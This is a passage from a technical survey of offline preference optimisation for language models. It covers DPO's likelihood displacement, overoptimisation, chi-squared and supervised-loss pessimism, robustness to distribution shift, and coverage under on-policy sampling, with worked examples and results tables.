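The newest experiments are in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (Zhang, Zhou and Cai, 2026), which also emphasises the model that judges responses. Zhang and colleagues trained Pythia models with 1.4 billion and 2.8 billion parameters on comparisons labelled by a larger reward model. DPO with three rounds of new responses beat offline DPO. A separate preference model, trained from the same starting point, estimated the true preference probabilities more accurately than the offline DPO policy. Zhang and colleagues conclude that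 the preference model is a key reason for the gap and say that Tang and Tajwar's groups overlooked its quality.

They then used the separate model to improve offline training. Their method estimates how likely each response in a recorded pair is to win, and trains the policy on that probability as well as on the recorded label. A narrow win then has less influence than a clear one. The method generated no new responses, performed about as well as repeated rounds of DPO, and took about 42% less training time. This suggests that better labels can provide some of the benefit of fresh samples. Better labels can't explain all of that benefit, since Tang and colleagues' shuffled data already had the online run's labels.

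Developers may not have a good judge. *Reward-aware Preference Optimization* (2025) reports that, with the same trusted judge, a 70-billion-parameter model had a win rate of 85.5% on AlpacaEval after online training and 81.0% after offline training. But it cautions that online training is not necessarily better when developers have only human-labelled pairs, because they must first train a reward model on those pairs.

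Fresh samples are also limited to what the model can already produce. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) notes that online preference training cannot by itself overcome this limit when good behaviour is rare. In the tax example, new samples from the starting model would almost never include the correct worked answer.

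## Probability that moves to unrated responses, 2024 and 2025

DPO training is meant to make the preferred response in each pair more likely and the rejected one less likely. In 2024, several groups reported that both often become less likely. Because probabilities sum to 1, other responses must then become more likely, and most of those are unrated.

In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this *likelihood displacement*. They define it as occurring when the training loss and the average log-probability of the preferred responses both fall. They call it benign if the responses that gain probability are about as good as the preferred ones, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

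### Why the loss allows it

Suppose a model has to say whether it agrees with a statement, and a rater prefers the answer "No" to "Never". The table shows four possible answers and the DPO loss on this pair, with β = 1.

| Policy | No | Never | Maybe | Yes | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.64 | 0.16 | 0.06 | 0.14 | 0.69 |
| Intended | 0.72 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.13 | 0.41 |
| Displaced | 0.20 | 0.025 | 0.075 | 0.70 | 0.41 |

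Under the reference policy, "No" is 4 times as likely as "Never". Both trained policies raise this ratio to 8, so they have the same loss, but the displaced policy usually answers "Yes". The coverage proofs used a similar pair of policies but included an answer that the reference policy never gives. In this example, every answer starts with a reasonable probability, so the problem is not limited to rare responses.

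DPO's derivation includes a KL penalty, but Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026) proved in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* that the same loss also follows from a weaker objective, whose penalty counts only the responses in the dataset. Each of those responses adds π log(π/π₀) to the penalty, where π₀ is its original probability and π is its new one. This term is smallest when π is π₀/e, or about 37% of the original probability. If the penalty counted every response, lowering the probability of one would increase the penalty on others, but the weaker objective doesn't penalize probability on unrated responses. So if some unrated response has a reward at least as high as the rated ones, the best policy for that objective cuts every rated response to 37% of its original probability or less. The theorem describes ideal solutions, and gradient training may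 stop well before reaching one.

### When the unrated response is better

Displacement can be exactly what a developer wants. If both responses in a pair are poor, a good policy should rarely produce either. Song and colleagues give an example with three responses, each described by two features. The reward is 1 times the first feature plus 10 times the second. (The published example has these weights the other way round, which would make y₁ the best response and contradict its conclusion.)

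| Response | Features | True reward | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| y₁ | (1, 0) | 1 | 0.33 | 0.09 |
| y₂ | (½, ½) | 5.5 | 0.33 | 0.24 |
| y₃ | (0, 1) | 10 | 0.33 | 0.67 |

The dataset compares only y₁ and y₂. With enough comparisons, the model learns that the reward of y₂ is 4.5 higher than that of y₁. Going from y₁ to y₂ lowers the first feature by ½ and raises the second by ½. Going from y₂ to y₃ makes the same change again, so a linear model predicts another gain of 4.5. With β = 4.5, each step multiplies the probability by e, or about 2.7, which gives the last column. Both y₁ and y₂ become less likely, while y₃, the best response, becomes more likely even though no comparison in the dataset includes it.

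This works because the feature vectors of the recorded responses point in enough different directions. Song and colleagues measure coverage in this setting by φᵀΣ⁻¹φ, where φ is a response's feature vector and Σ is the average of φφᵀ over the data. If y₁ and y₂ appear equally often, the measure is 2 for each of them and 10 for y₃, whereas the ordinary coverage ratio for y₃ is infinite. Because the data are comparisons, the feature difference between y₃ and a recorded response must also be a linear combination of the feature differences between responses that raters compared, as it is here. The true reward must also be linear in the features, as in Zhu and colleagues' four-action example. If y₃ were a bad answer for a reason that neither feature captured, training would raise its probability just as much.

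Song and colleagues also ran simulations. In the first, they described 100 responses with 16 shared features and generated 10,000 comparisons among only 50 of the responses. Both DPO and an online method made the preferred responses less likely on average, but made the best response, which was not in the data, more likely. They then removed the shared features, so that nothing learned about one response applied to another. With 500 responses and comparisons among half of them, DPO still moved probability to the unrated half, but it could make poor responses more likely as easily as good ones.

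### How similar answers cause displacement

A language model's features come from its training, and they may generalise in the wrong direction. Razin and colleagues showed this by training models with DPO on a single prompt with one-token answers in each run. The table gives the largest fall in the preferred answer's probability during training, averaged over runs with different prompts.

| Model | Preferred and rejected | Probability of preferred answer | Notable answers that gained |
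|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | No, Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | "Yes", variants of "No" |
| Gemma-2B | No, Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | "Yeah", variants of "No" |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes, No | 0.99 → 0.03 | Variants of "Yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure, Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | "Maybe", "No", "Never", variants of "Sure" |

Some of this is trivial, since lowercase "yes" is as good as "Yes". The harmful shifts could also be brief. In OLMo-1B, "Yes" gained 0.40 on average in the first 5 updates, but by update 25 most of the probability had moved to "no" with a leading space. Still, because the experiment used only one training example, it rules out several earlier explanations, such as conflicts between examples.

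The mechanism involves two sets of numbers inside the model. The model turns the text so far into a vector h, called a hidden embedding. Each token z in the vocabulary has its own vector, W_z, and the model calculates the token's score as W_z · h. Higher scores become higher probabilities. Training the model to prefer token a to token b moves h in the direction W_a − W_b, so the score of any other token z changes in proportion to

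W_z · (W_a − W_b).

If a and b are similar, the subtraction cancels most of what they share, which may include the meaning the developer wanted to reinforce. Suppose each word's vector is a single number measuring how strongly the word expresses disagreement: 3 for "Never", 2 for "No", 0 for "Maybe" and −2 for "Yes". Then W_a − W_b is −1, and training pushes the model away from disagreement. If h moves by log 2 in that direction, the weights of "Never", "No", "Maybe" and "Yes" change by factors of 1/8, 1/4, 1 and 4. Rescaling them to sum to 1 gives the displaced policy in the first table.

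Real vectors have thousands of dimensions, but the measurements fit this picture. In Gemma-2B, the difference between the vectors for "No" and "Never" has a component of length 0.16 along the vector for "No" and one of length 3.14 at right angles to it. Training also changes the token vectors, which favours the preferred answer. Razin and colleagues proved that if h stayed fixed, training on a single pair could never lower the probability of a preferred one-token answer.

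For longer responses, they derived a measure called the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. If H_a and H_b are the sums of the hidden embeddings over all the tokens of the preferred and rejected responses,

CHES = H_a · H_b − H_a · H_a.

A higher score means the two responses are more similar and should predict more displacement. To test this, the researchers trained models on sets of 512 pairs with different scores. On UltraFeedback, sets with higher scores always produced more displacement, and training on low-scoring pairs made the preferred responses more likely. The number of edits needed to turn one response into the other, which earlier work had suggested as a warning sign, did not predict displacement.

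### Refusal training that reduces refusals

Razin and colleagues then tried to make two chat models refuse unsafe requests more often. They took about 370 training prompts from SORRY-Bench, a set of such requests, and had each model write two responses to every prompt. A judge model labelled each response as a refusal or not. If only one response was a refusal, it was marked as preferred. If both were of the same kind, a reward model picked the preferred one.

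After one pass of DPO, Gemma-2B-IT's refusal rate on these prompts fell from 80.5% to 54.8%, and Llama-3-8B-Instruct's fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. The rates on held-out prompts fell by similar amounts. In one example, Llama had originally given two refusals to a request for an email recruiting retired women into a pyramid scheme, but it wrote the email after training.

Both models already refused most requests, so both responses were refusals for more than 70% of the prompts. Training on such a pair resembles training on "No" and "Never". Refusal rates fell whether the researchers trained only on these pairs or only on pairs of two non-refusals. Poor coverage at the start of training can't explain the drop, because the model being trained had written all the responses itself.

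The researchers tried three remedies. The first combined the DPO loss with ordinary fine-tuning on the preferred responses. The second replaced the data with human-labelled pairs of responses from other models, with one refusal and one non-refusal in each pair. The third kept only the 5% of the original pairs (about 18) with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores.

| Training | Change in log-probability of preferred responses, Gemma | Same, Llama | Refusal rate |
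|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on all pairs | −59.2 | −48.1 | Fell sharply |
| DPO with added fine-tuning | +20.2 | +28.6 | Did not fall |
| DPO on human-labelled pairs | +54.6 | +24.9 | Did not fall |
| DPO on filtered pairs | −45.7 | −27.7 | Rose more than with added fine-tuning |

Even with the filter, the preferred refusals lost a great deal of probability. That probability presumably moved to other refusals instead of to compliance, so the displacement did no harm. The log-probability of the preferred responses is therefore a poor guide to safety. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs gave similar results, but refusal rates fell again when the researchers kept more.

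Each pair in a fixed dataset of refusals determines which of two recorded answers should be more likely relative to the other, but not where the probability taken from the discouraged answer should go. If a developer trains a model against one set of instructions for making a weapon, that probability could move to a refusal, to nonsense, or to the same instructions in different words. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) makes the related point that a response absent from the data receives no preference signal.

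Pairing each refusal with a harmful answer reduces the risk, because the difference between them then has more to do with safety. But the developer still has to sample new responses from the trained model and have someone judge them to find out what replaced the discouraged answers.

### Overoptimisation without a reward model

Gao and colleagues had found that too much optimisation against a reward model eventually lowers true quality. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, looked for the same pattern in methods that have no separate reward model. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO, IPO and SLiC, a related method that stops widening the gap between two responses once it reaches a fixed margin. For each method, they tried seven values of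 β and had GPT-4 compare the models' summaries with those in the dataset.

As KL divergence increased, the win rate generally rose and then fell. The smallest model moved furthest from its reference policy and began to deteriorate almost immediately. IPO kept the divergence lower than the other methods, and the largest model showed little or no overoptimisation with IPO. When the KL penalty was weak, most runs of the largest model performed best after a quarter of the data. They got worse before any pair was repeated, so repetition did not cause the decline.

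Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning also fits these curves, with the win rate in place of the gold score. The fit is weak evidence for a shared mechanism, because a simple quadratic in the square root of the KL divergence fits about as well.

Among models of the same size, neither the training loss nor the accuracy of the implicit reward on preference pairs predicted the win rate. Response length explained more of the implicit reward in smaller models, which suggests that weaker models extrapolate more from simple features. But correcting for length did not remove the overoptimisation.

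Rafailov and colleagues also plotted the win rate against the fall in the preferred responses' probability and found the same hump, with the win rate improving with moderate falls and declining with large ones. They argue that some fall is unavoidable when the reference policy has learned to imitate the preferred responses, because the average of log(π/π₀) over those responses is then roughly −KL(π₀ ‖ π), which is negative whenever the two policies differ. Song and colleagues object that the reference policy more often resembles the whole dataset, including the rejected responses.

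### Later explanations and current practice

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, give a different account of where the probability goes, which they call the *squeezing effect*. When an update pushes down an unlikely token, the scores of the other tokens rise in proportion to their current probabilities. A token with a probability of 0.60 gets 12 times the boost of a token with 0.05, and an even larger share of the next boost. Long training can therefore concentrate probability on the tokens that were already most likely. In the tax example, pushing down refusals would mainly raise the probability of the generic advice, which starts at 90%, and hardly raise that of the correct worked answer. *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) reports a similar shift during DPO, towards a response that was already likely under the starting model.

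Researchers disagree about how much of the problem comes from the loss. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) found that the combined probability of the preferred and rejected responses fell steadily, and attributed the fall to both the loss and the offline data. *Gradient Imbalance in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) argues that the lack of regularisation towards the reference policy is a more likely cause. It also proves that DPO's learning process can't give probability to an unseen response that starts with none. This proof is a fair criticism of some earlier examples, but it offers little reassurance about language models, because they give almost every response some probability.

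Displacement matters more for tasks with few correct answers. *Surgical Post-Training* (2026) points out that in reasoning problems, making the right answer more likely than one particular wrong answer isn't enough. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) cites four earlier papers in which DPO tended to make models worse at mathematics and reasoning.

A common precaution is to add a term that rewards the model for keeping the preferred response likely:

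loss = DPO loss − λ × log π(a | x).

This is the added fine-tuning that Razin and colleagues tested. *Ada-RS* (2026) uses such a term to stabilise DPO when training models to decide whether a problem needs explicit reasoning. In *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026), the preferred responses largely kept their probability with a similar term, but the experiments did not test whether they would have lost it without the term. The term directly protects only the recorded wording, so other good answers may still become less likely.

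Other researchers have changed the loss itself. Pipano and colleagues developed SquaredPO, which replaces the KL penalty with one that is smallest when a response keeps its original probability. In effect, β doubles for a response whose probability has halved. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to summarise Reddit posts and measured how often GPT-4 preferred its summaries to those of the starting model.

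| Passes through the data | DPO | SquaredPO |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.8% | 50.8% |
| 2 | 45.0% | 50.6% |
| 4 | 34.7% | 51.0% |

SquaredPO prevented the collapse but barely improved on the starting model. With DPO, 99.6% of the preferred responses that lost probability in the first pass lost more in every later pass, compared with 4.2% with SquaredPO. After a single pass, the two methods scored nearly the same on general chat benchmarks.

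No modified loss has clearly replaced DPO. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* cites a 2026 comparison in which none of 20 variants outperformed DPO after a correction for multiple tests. Razin and colleagues suspect that displacement is often harmless in general instruction training, where many answers are acceptable.

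## Objectives that distrust thinly covered responses, 2024 to 2026

When training on a fixed dataset makes a model worse, the dataset may contain too little information for any method to do better, or the method may use that information badly. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue that the problem is the method whenever the data cover a good policy. They attribute this to the KL penalty, which they consider too weak to keep a policy away from responses that the dataset hardly contains, and propose a small change to DPO that strengthens the penalty.

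### A wrong reward for a rare response

Their main example has one prompt and four possible responses. The table shows the calculation for 1,000 preference pairs, with β = 0.05. The reference policy generated all the responses in the dataset.

| Response | Reference policy | True reward | Estimated reward | DPO | Chi-squared method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a₀ | 50% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 4.3% | 99.5% |
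| a₁ | 0.05% | 1 | 0 | about 0 | about 0 |
| a₂ | 0.05% | 0 | 1 | 95.7% | 0.5% |
| a₃ | 49.9% | 0 | 0 | about 0 | about 0 |

The learner considers only two reward functions, the true one and another that swaps the rewards of a₁ and a₂. There is about a 14% chance that neither response appears in the dataset, in which case both reward functions fit the data equally well and the learner may pick the wrong one.

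DPO then nearly always gives a₂, and its average true reward is about 0.02. Missing information explains part of this failure, since no method could reliably find a₁ with these data. But half of the recorded responses are a₀, and always giving a₀ would earn 0.5. The chi-squared method earns almost exactly that, even though it uses the same wrong reward function. Poor coverage still limits what any method can achieve, and *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) proves a worst-case lower bound on the error of every purely offline method.

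A larger β would help DPO here, and with β = 0.15 it would give a₀ about 94% of the time. Huang and colleagues therefore add a second prompt, for which a₀ is only slightly better than the other responses, so that a large β stops DPO from learning the difference. They prove that, whatever the value of β, DPO can then fall short of the policy that always gives a₀ by at least a constant divided by log n, where n is the number of pairs and a₁ and a₂ become rarer as n grows. The chi-squared method's shortfall is at most proportional to 1/√n. Quadrupling n halves 1/√n, but halving 1/log n requires squaring n, for example from 1,000 to a million.

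### From the KL penalty to the chi-squared penalty

Let w be the coverage ratio π(y | x) / π₀(y | x). The KL divergence is the average of log w over the trained policy's responses, while the chi-squared penalty uses the average of w over the same responses.

Suppose the trained policy gives a probability of 0.1 to a response that the reference policy gives once in a million. The ratio is 100,000, and its logarithm is about 11.5. This response adds 0.1 × 11.5, or about 1.15, to the KL divergence, but it adds 10,000 to the average ratio. Huang and colleagues' version of the chi-squared divergence includes a factor of ½, so the response adds 5,000 to that divergence.

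With β = 0.05, the KL penalty for this response is about 0.06. If the reward model scores the response 1 point higher than the alternatives, the policy gains 0.1, which is more than the penalty. The chi-squared penalty is 250, which no score between 0 and 1 could outweigh.

The average ratio is a good measure of risk because it limits how far reward errors can grow when the policy changes. Let ε² be the average squared error in the estimated difference in reward between two of the reference policy's responses. If we replace one of the two with a response from the trained policy, the average error is at most

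ε × √C, where C is the average of w over the trained policy's responses.

A penalty of (β/2) × C is enough to offset this error, because

ε√C − (β/2) × C ≤ ε²/(2β)

for every possible C. A policy therefore can't gain more than ε²/(2β) by moving to responses with overestimated rewards, however rare they are. This is a form of pessimism, since the penalty grows with the uncertainty about the policy's responses. The KL penalty grows too slowly to do the same.

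### Chi-squared preference optimisation

Huang and colleagues call their method χPO, for chi-squared preference optimisation. It needs no new samples during training, unlike HyPO. The derivation follows DPO's but starts from an objective with both penalties:

average of [ r(x, y) − β log w − (β/2) × w ], over responses y drawn from π.

For the policy that maximises this objective, the reward satisfies

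r(x, y) = β(w + log w) + a constant for each prompt.

DPO has log w where this formula has w + log w. The constant again cancels when we compare two responses, so the loss for a pair in which the rater preferred a to b is

−log σ( β(w_a + log w_a) − β(w_b + log w_b) ).

This changes one line of DPO's code. The full method also clips the difference inside σ to twice the largest possible reward. The log term is necessary because, with the chi-squared penalty alone, the best policy may give some responses a probability of exactly zero, and the formula for the reward then fails. But the log term can have a much smaller weight without affecting the guarantee.

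For the earlier preference pair with β = 0.1, the DPO loss was 0.37. The preferred response has a ratio of about 55, so under χPO the implicit rewards differ by 6.3 instead of 0.8, and the loss is only 0.002. The new term therefore limits increases in probability but has little effect on decreases, because w is close to zero for a response that has lost most of its probability.

If rewards lie between 0 and R, the ideal χPO policy raises a response's probability by a factor of at most 1 + R/β. With only a KL penalty, the limit is exp(R/β). For R = 1 and β = 0.05, these limits are 21 and about 485 million.

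### What the guarantee assumes

The guarantee compares the trained policy with any other policy, π*, that a developer might hope to match. With a suitable β, the shortfall is at most a constant times

V × exp(2R) × √( C* × log(M/δ) / n ).

C* is the average coverage ratio of π*, M is the number of policies that training could return, and δ is the accepted chance of failure. The formula contains no coverage term for any other policy, so single-policy coverage is enough.

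In the tax example, C* is about 640 for the policy that gives the worked answer C 80% of the time, but only about 8 for the policy that favours the refusal B. The guarantee covers both policies but requires about 78 times as many comparisons for the first. The best β depends on C*, which the developer usually doesn't know. Huang and colleagues give a setting of β that doesn't require knowing C*, but the shortfall then grows with C* instead of with its square root.

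The proof relies on several assumptions:

- People choose according to the Bradley-Terry model, with rewards between 0 and R.
- The reference policy wrote the responses in the dataset.
- The network can represent the ideal χPO policy.
- For every policy that training could return, the implicit rewards of any two responses to a prompt differ by at most V.

The result depends heavily on the last assumption, which rules out the kind of policy with which DPO failed in the 2024 proofs. Huang and colleagues argue that the assumption is reasonable for χPO because the ideal χPO policy satisfies it. A similar assumption would be of little use for DPO, whose ideal policy may need ratios as high as exp(R/β).

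As with DPO, the limit is hard to enforce on responses outside the dataset, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that checking all pairs may be impractical. They also analyse a version with a separate reward model, whose scores are easy to clip. This version has a guarantee that doesn't depend on V, but it uses a method such as PPO, so the developer has to go back to generating responses during training.

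### Summaries and the cost of caution

Huang and colleagues compared χPO with DPO on summaries of Reddit posts, using a Pythia model with 1 billion parameters. The table shows how often GPT-4o preferred the model's summary to the one in the dataset, with standard errors over three runs.

| β | Passes through the data | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% ± 1.3 | 55.8% ± 2.1 |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% ± 0.6 | 50.3% ± 0.8 |
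| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% ± 1.6 | 38.0% ± 0.7 |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% ± 1.6 | 14.7% ± 3.9 |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% ± 2.3 | 3.4% ± 1.5 |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% ± 0.8 | 0.5% ± 0.2 |

With the standard settings in the first row, the two methods performed about equally. χPO did better with long training and a small β, which severely degraded DPO's performance. However, χPO did not entirely prevent overoptimisation, since its win rate also fell after four passes with β = 0.05.

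The experiment is an imperfect test of the theory. Large ratios sometimes made training unstable, so most of the reported runs replaced w in the loss with its fourth root. For a ratio of 100,000, the fourth root is about 18, which makes the penalty much weaker. Huang and colleagues say that a similar guarantee holds for this milder penalty, though it improves more slowly as the dataset grows, but they do not write out the proof. They also searched over the power of w and the weight of the log term, two settings that DPO does not have.

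Extra caution also makes it harder to raise the probability of a rare response that is good. In the tax example, DPO's objective with β = 0.1 raised the probability of the worked answer C from 0.1% to about 96%. With the same rewards and β, the objective behind χPO raises it only to about 0.9%. To get C 80% of the time, the developer would have to lower β to about 0.0012.

The problem is less severe when many wordings are acceptable, because each wording can gain probability separately. But if the reference policy rarely gives a correct answer in any form, χPO will keep correct answers rare unless β is very small.

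### DPO with an added supervised loss

Some developers already added a term to DPO that keeps the preferred responses likely. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, showed that this term can also be a form of pessimism. Their method, regularised preference optimisation (RPO), comes from a worst-case problem much like the one in FREEHAND:

1. For each policy, find a reward function that fits the recorded choices well but makes the policy look poor compared with a baseline, such as the preferred responses in the dataset. Choose the policy that does best in this worst case, with a KL penalty.
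2. Reverse the order by choosing the reward function first and then the best policy for it. As in the derivation of DPO, this policy has an exact formula, and its average reward minus the KL penalty is β log Z(x).
3. Subtract the reward of a baseline response y. By DPO's formula for the reward, the result is −β log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)).

The reference policy is fixed, so making this last quantity small means making the baseline responses likely. When the preferred responses are the baseline, adding this term to the DPO loss gives the kind of loss developers were already using. In Xu and colleagues' three-response example, DPO could give the unseen y₃ a probability of 0.9. The extra term rules this out because it is smallest when the preferred response, y₁, has a probability of 1.

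Liu and colleagues proved that the worst-case method can do nearly as well as any policy the data cover, with a shortfall that shrinks as 1/√N for N comparisons. Their measure of coverage, like FREEHAND's, accounts for how the reward functions generalise. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their own technique can't use this generalisation.

The guarantee carries over to the practical loss only if step 2 doesn't change the answer. Liu and colleagues ensure this by assuming a convexity condition, which holds, for example, if the set of reward functions contains every weighted average of any two of its members. Linear rewards satisfy this, but a neural network of fixed size generally can't reproduce the average of two other networks exactly.

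Huang and colleagues prove that without convexity, the added supervised loss can fail in the same way as DPO. In the four-response example, the policies for the two reward functions are identical except that the probabilities of a₁ and a₂ are swapped. If neither response appears in the data, each recorded response has the same probability under both policies, so the supervised loss is also the same. Training may therefore still return the policy that favours a₂, however large the weight on that loss.

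If the set also contained the average of the two reward functions, a₁ and a₂ would both have an estimated reward of 0.5, the same as a₀. With β = 0.05, the supervised loss would favour the resulting policy, which gives a₀ more than 99% of the time. Huang and colleagues make the same criticism of related methods proposed in 2024 by Cen and colleagues and by Fisch and colleagues. The counterexample depends on the set containing only two reward functions, so it shows that the guarantee can fail but not how often a large network would behave this way.

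Liu and colleagues tested RPO on two models with about 7 billion parameters, using the same β for RPO and DPO. The table shows MT-Bench scores out of 10 and length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

| Model family and method | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral, DPO | 7.28 | 21.2% |
| Mistral, RPO | 7.38 | 23.3% |
| Gemma, DPO | 7.69 | 15.4% |
| Gemma, RPO | 7.92 | 15.5% |

On prompts from the same source as the training data, RPO's responses won 56% of comparisons against DPO's for Mistral and 54% for Gemma, with GPT-4 as the judge. Each figure comes from only 150 examples, so either could be due to chance. RPO kept the probability of the preferred responses noticeably higher than DPO did, which is the purpose of its extra term. RPO gave small improvements in ordinary training, whereas χPO's main benefit appeared in settings where DPO collapsed.

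### Preferences that no single reward explains

Both guarantees assume that people's choices follow a reward. Huang and colleagues also proved that without this assumption, single-policy coverage is not enough for any offline method.

If preferences can be circular, there may be no best response in the usual sense. The goal is then a *minimax winner*, a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. A simple example shows why covering this policy isn't sufficient. Suppose the dataset contains equal numbers of responses A and B, which raters consider equally good, and never contains C. Two cases are consistent with these data:

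- C always beats A but loses to B 75% of the time, so B is the minimax winner.
- C always beats B but loses to A 75% of the time, so A is the minimax winner.

In both cases, the winner makes up half of the data and has a coverage ratio of 2. But the comparisons of A and B look the same in both cases, so collecting more of them doesn't help determine which case is the true one. Even the best compromise, which gives each response a third of the time, loses to some response in about 58% of comparisons.

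A single reward would rule out both cases, because if A and B had equal rewards, C would have the same chance of beating each. Without such a reward, the learner must compare its policy with possible challengers, so the data have to cover those challengers too. Huang and colleagues give an iterative version of χPO that works under a condition between single-policy and global coverage. Roughly, for every policy the learner might choose, the data must cover one of its strongest challengers.

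### How the loss affects the coverage problem

Poor coverage does more damage when errors in the reward barely change the training loss. For a family of methods that includes DPO and IPO, Agarwal and colleagues bounded the KL divergence from an ideal policy to the trained one. The bound increases with a coverage constant and decreases with the *curvature* of the loss, which measures how quickly the loss rises as the policy moves away from the one that minimizes it.

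DPO's logistic loss has little curvature when one response is much better than the other. Its second derivative is 0.25 when the implicit rewards are equal but only about 0.007 when they differ by 5. A policy's implicit rewards could therefore get a large difference wrong with almost no effect on the loss. If that error also affects responses that are common under the ideal policy but rare in the data, it matters far more in use than in training. IPO's squared loss has the same curvature everywhere, so errors still raise the loss noticeably when one response is clearly better.

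In a summarisation experiment, Agarwal and colleagues found that the squared loss outperformed the logistic loss, as the theory predicts. Removing the reference policy from the loss made the results slightly but consistently worse. Comparing the losses is complicated because each has its own ideal policy. The logistic loss recovers the true reward if people follow the Bradley-Terry model, while the squared loss does so if the probability of winning rises linearly with the difference in reward. The squared loss can therefore have a stronger bound even when its ideal policy is the wrong one.

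### When the prompts change

Penalties on unusual responses do not help with prompts missing from the data. Liu and colleagues extended their guarantee to new prompts by multiplying the bound by the largest ratio between a prompt's frequency in use and its frequency in training. If tax questions are 100 times as common in use as in training, the bound becomes 100 times as large, and returning it to its original size would take 10,000 times as many comparisons.

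To check this condition for their benchmarks, they converted each prompt into a list of 1,536 numbers representing its meaning, then reduced the lists to two dimensions for a plot. In the plot, the benchmark prompts overlapped with the training prompts. This is only weak evidence of coverage, because prompts that are close in the plot can be far apart in the original 1,536 dimensions.

*Distributionally robust* methods take a more active approach. They train the policy for the worst distribution within a chosen distance of the data. Jian and Yang (2026), in *TPO*, apply this idea to three kinds of change at once:

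- *Preferences.* The method assumes that up to a share ρ of the labels could be wrong. If the preferred response's implicit reward is higher by m, it adds ρ × m to the DPO loss. The loss then has its minimum at m = log((1 − ρ)/ρ), which is about 4.6 for ρ = 1% and 2.9 for ρ = 5%. DPO would keep increasing m.
- *Prompts.* Before each update, the method shifts the numerical representation of the prompt slightly, in a direction that increases the loss. The policy then trains on the shifted version.
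- *Groups.* The data are a mixture of groups of examples, whose proportions may change in use. The method gives more weight to the groups with the highest losses.

TPO leaves the recorded responses unchanged, so it doesn't model a shift towards unrated responses.

Jian and Yang tested it on data about emotions with two small models. They changed the prompts using synonyms, altered the mixture of six groups, and changed the reward behind the preferences. The table shows how often the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model ranked pairs of responses correctly.

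| Change in the test data | DPO, average | TPO, average | DPO, worst group | TPO, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.9% | 87.0% | 77.8% | 85.1% |
| Groups | 81.8% | 84.6% | 76.2% | 81.7% |
| Prompts | 83.2% | 85.5% | 77.0% | 82.6% |
| Preferences | 82.9% | 85.4% | 78.2% | 82.3% |
| All three | 82.6% | 85.3% | 76.4% | 79.9% |

TPO improved average accuracy by 2 to 3 percentage points when the test data changed, and it raised the worst group's accuracy by more. WDPO, an earlier robust method that treats all changes in the data together, came close to TPO on changed prompts, with an average of 85.1%. TPO also had the best average accuracy in every setting with a 1-billion-parameter Llama model.

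These results concern ranking, and Tang and colleagues had found that ranking accuracy is a poor predictor of the quality of the responses a policy writes. Replacing words with synonyms is also a mild change. A small shift in a prompt's representation may prepare the policy for a rephrased question, but it can't supply judgements about tax if the dataset contains no tax questions.

The theory has a similar limit. Jian and Yang proved that the trained parameters approach the best ones for the robust objective, but only for a simplified policy with fixed features. Their proof also assumes that the compared responses differ in every direction of those features, which is a demanding form of coverage. The error bound is inversely proportional to the fourth root of the smallest group's size, so halving the bound requires the smallest group to be 16 times as large.

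A comparison of TPO with DPO on general benchmarks used newly generated responses and Llama models of up to 8 billion parameters. The clearest gain was on IFEval, a test of following instructions, where the largest model scored 75.4 with DPO, 79.6 with TPO at ρ = 0.5%, and 77.5 with TPO at ρ = 1%. Scores on tests of knowledge and reasoning changed little.

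## Fresh sampling and the starting model's coverage, 2025 and 2026

Pessimistic objectives work within the coverage a dataset already has. A developer who can still get responses labelled can also improve that coverage by sampling from the model as it learns. Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, analysed repeated rounds of on-policy DPO. They proved that if each batch is large enough, each round produces a model whose samples cover the target policy better, which makes the next batch more informative.

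In the tax example, the starting model gives the worked answer C a probability of 0.001, so among 10,000 pairs of its responses, only about 20 compare C with another answer. Those 20 may be enough to show that C is good. If training on them raises C's probability to 30%, about 4,200 of the next 10,000 pairs will compare C with another answer. A developer who kept sampling from the starting model would need about 2.1 million pairs to get that many.

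### Coverage measured by features

Kim and colleagues describe each response by d numerical features, φ(x, y), and consider policies of the form

π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) × exp(θ · φ(x, y)),

where the length of the weight vector θ is at most R. The target policy has weights θ* and is the exact solution of the RLHF objective for the true reward. The learner's error is the distance between its weights and θ*. This is a stricter measure than average reward, because a model could earn a high reward by repeating one good answer and still be far from the target.

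Their definition of coverage depends on how much the features of responses vary. The coverage constant C is the smallest number such that, in every direction of feature space, the variance of the target policy's responses is at most C times the variance of responses from the policy that generates the data. If politeness has a variance of 0.1 across the target's responses and 0.001 across the sampled ones, C is at least 100. The definition suits preference pairs because comparing two responses gives no information about a feature that is the same in both. C is never larger than the largest probability ratio, and it can be much smaller if rare responses share their features with common ones.

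The proof needs several assumptions:

- Raters follow the Bradley-Terry model, and every round brings new labels from the same accurate source.
- The features are fixed, and the policy can represent the target exactly.
- The target policy's responses vary in every direction of the features.
- The rewards are bounded, and coverage worsens in a fairly regular way as a policy moves away from the target.

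### The offline limit and the faster rate

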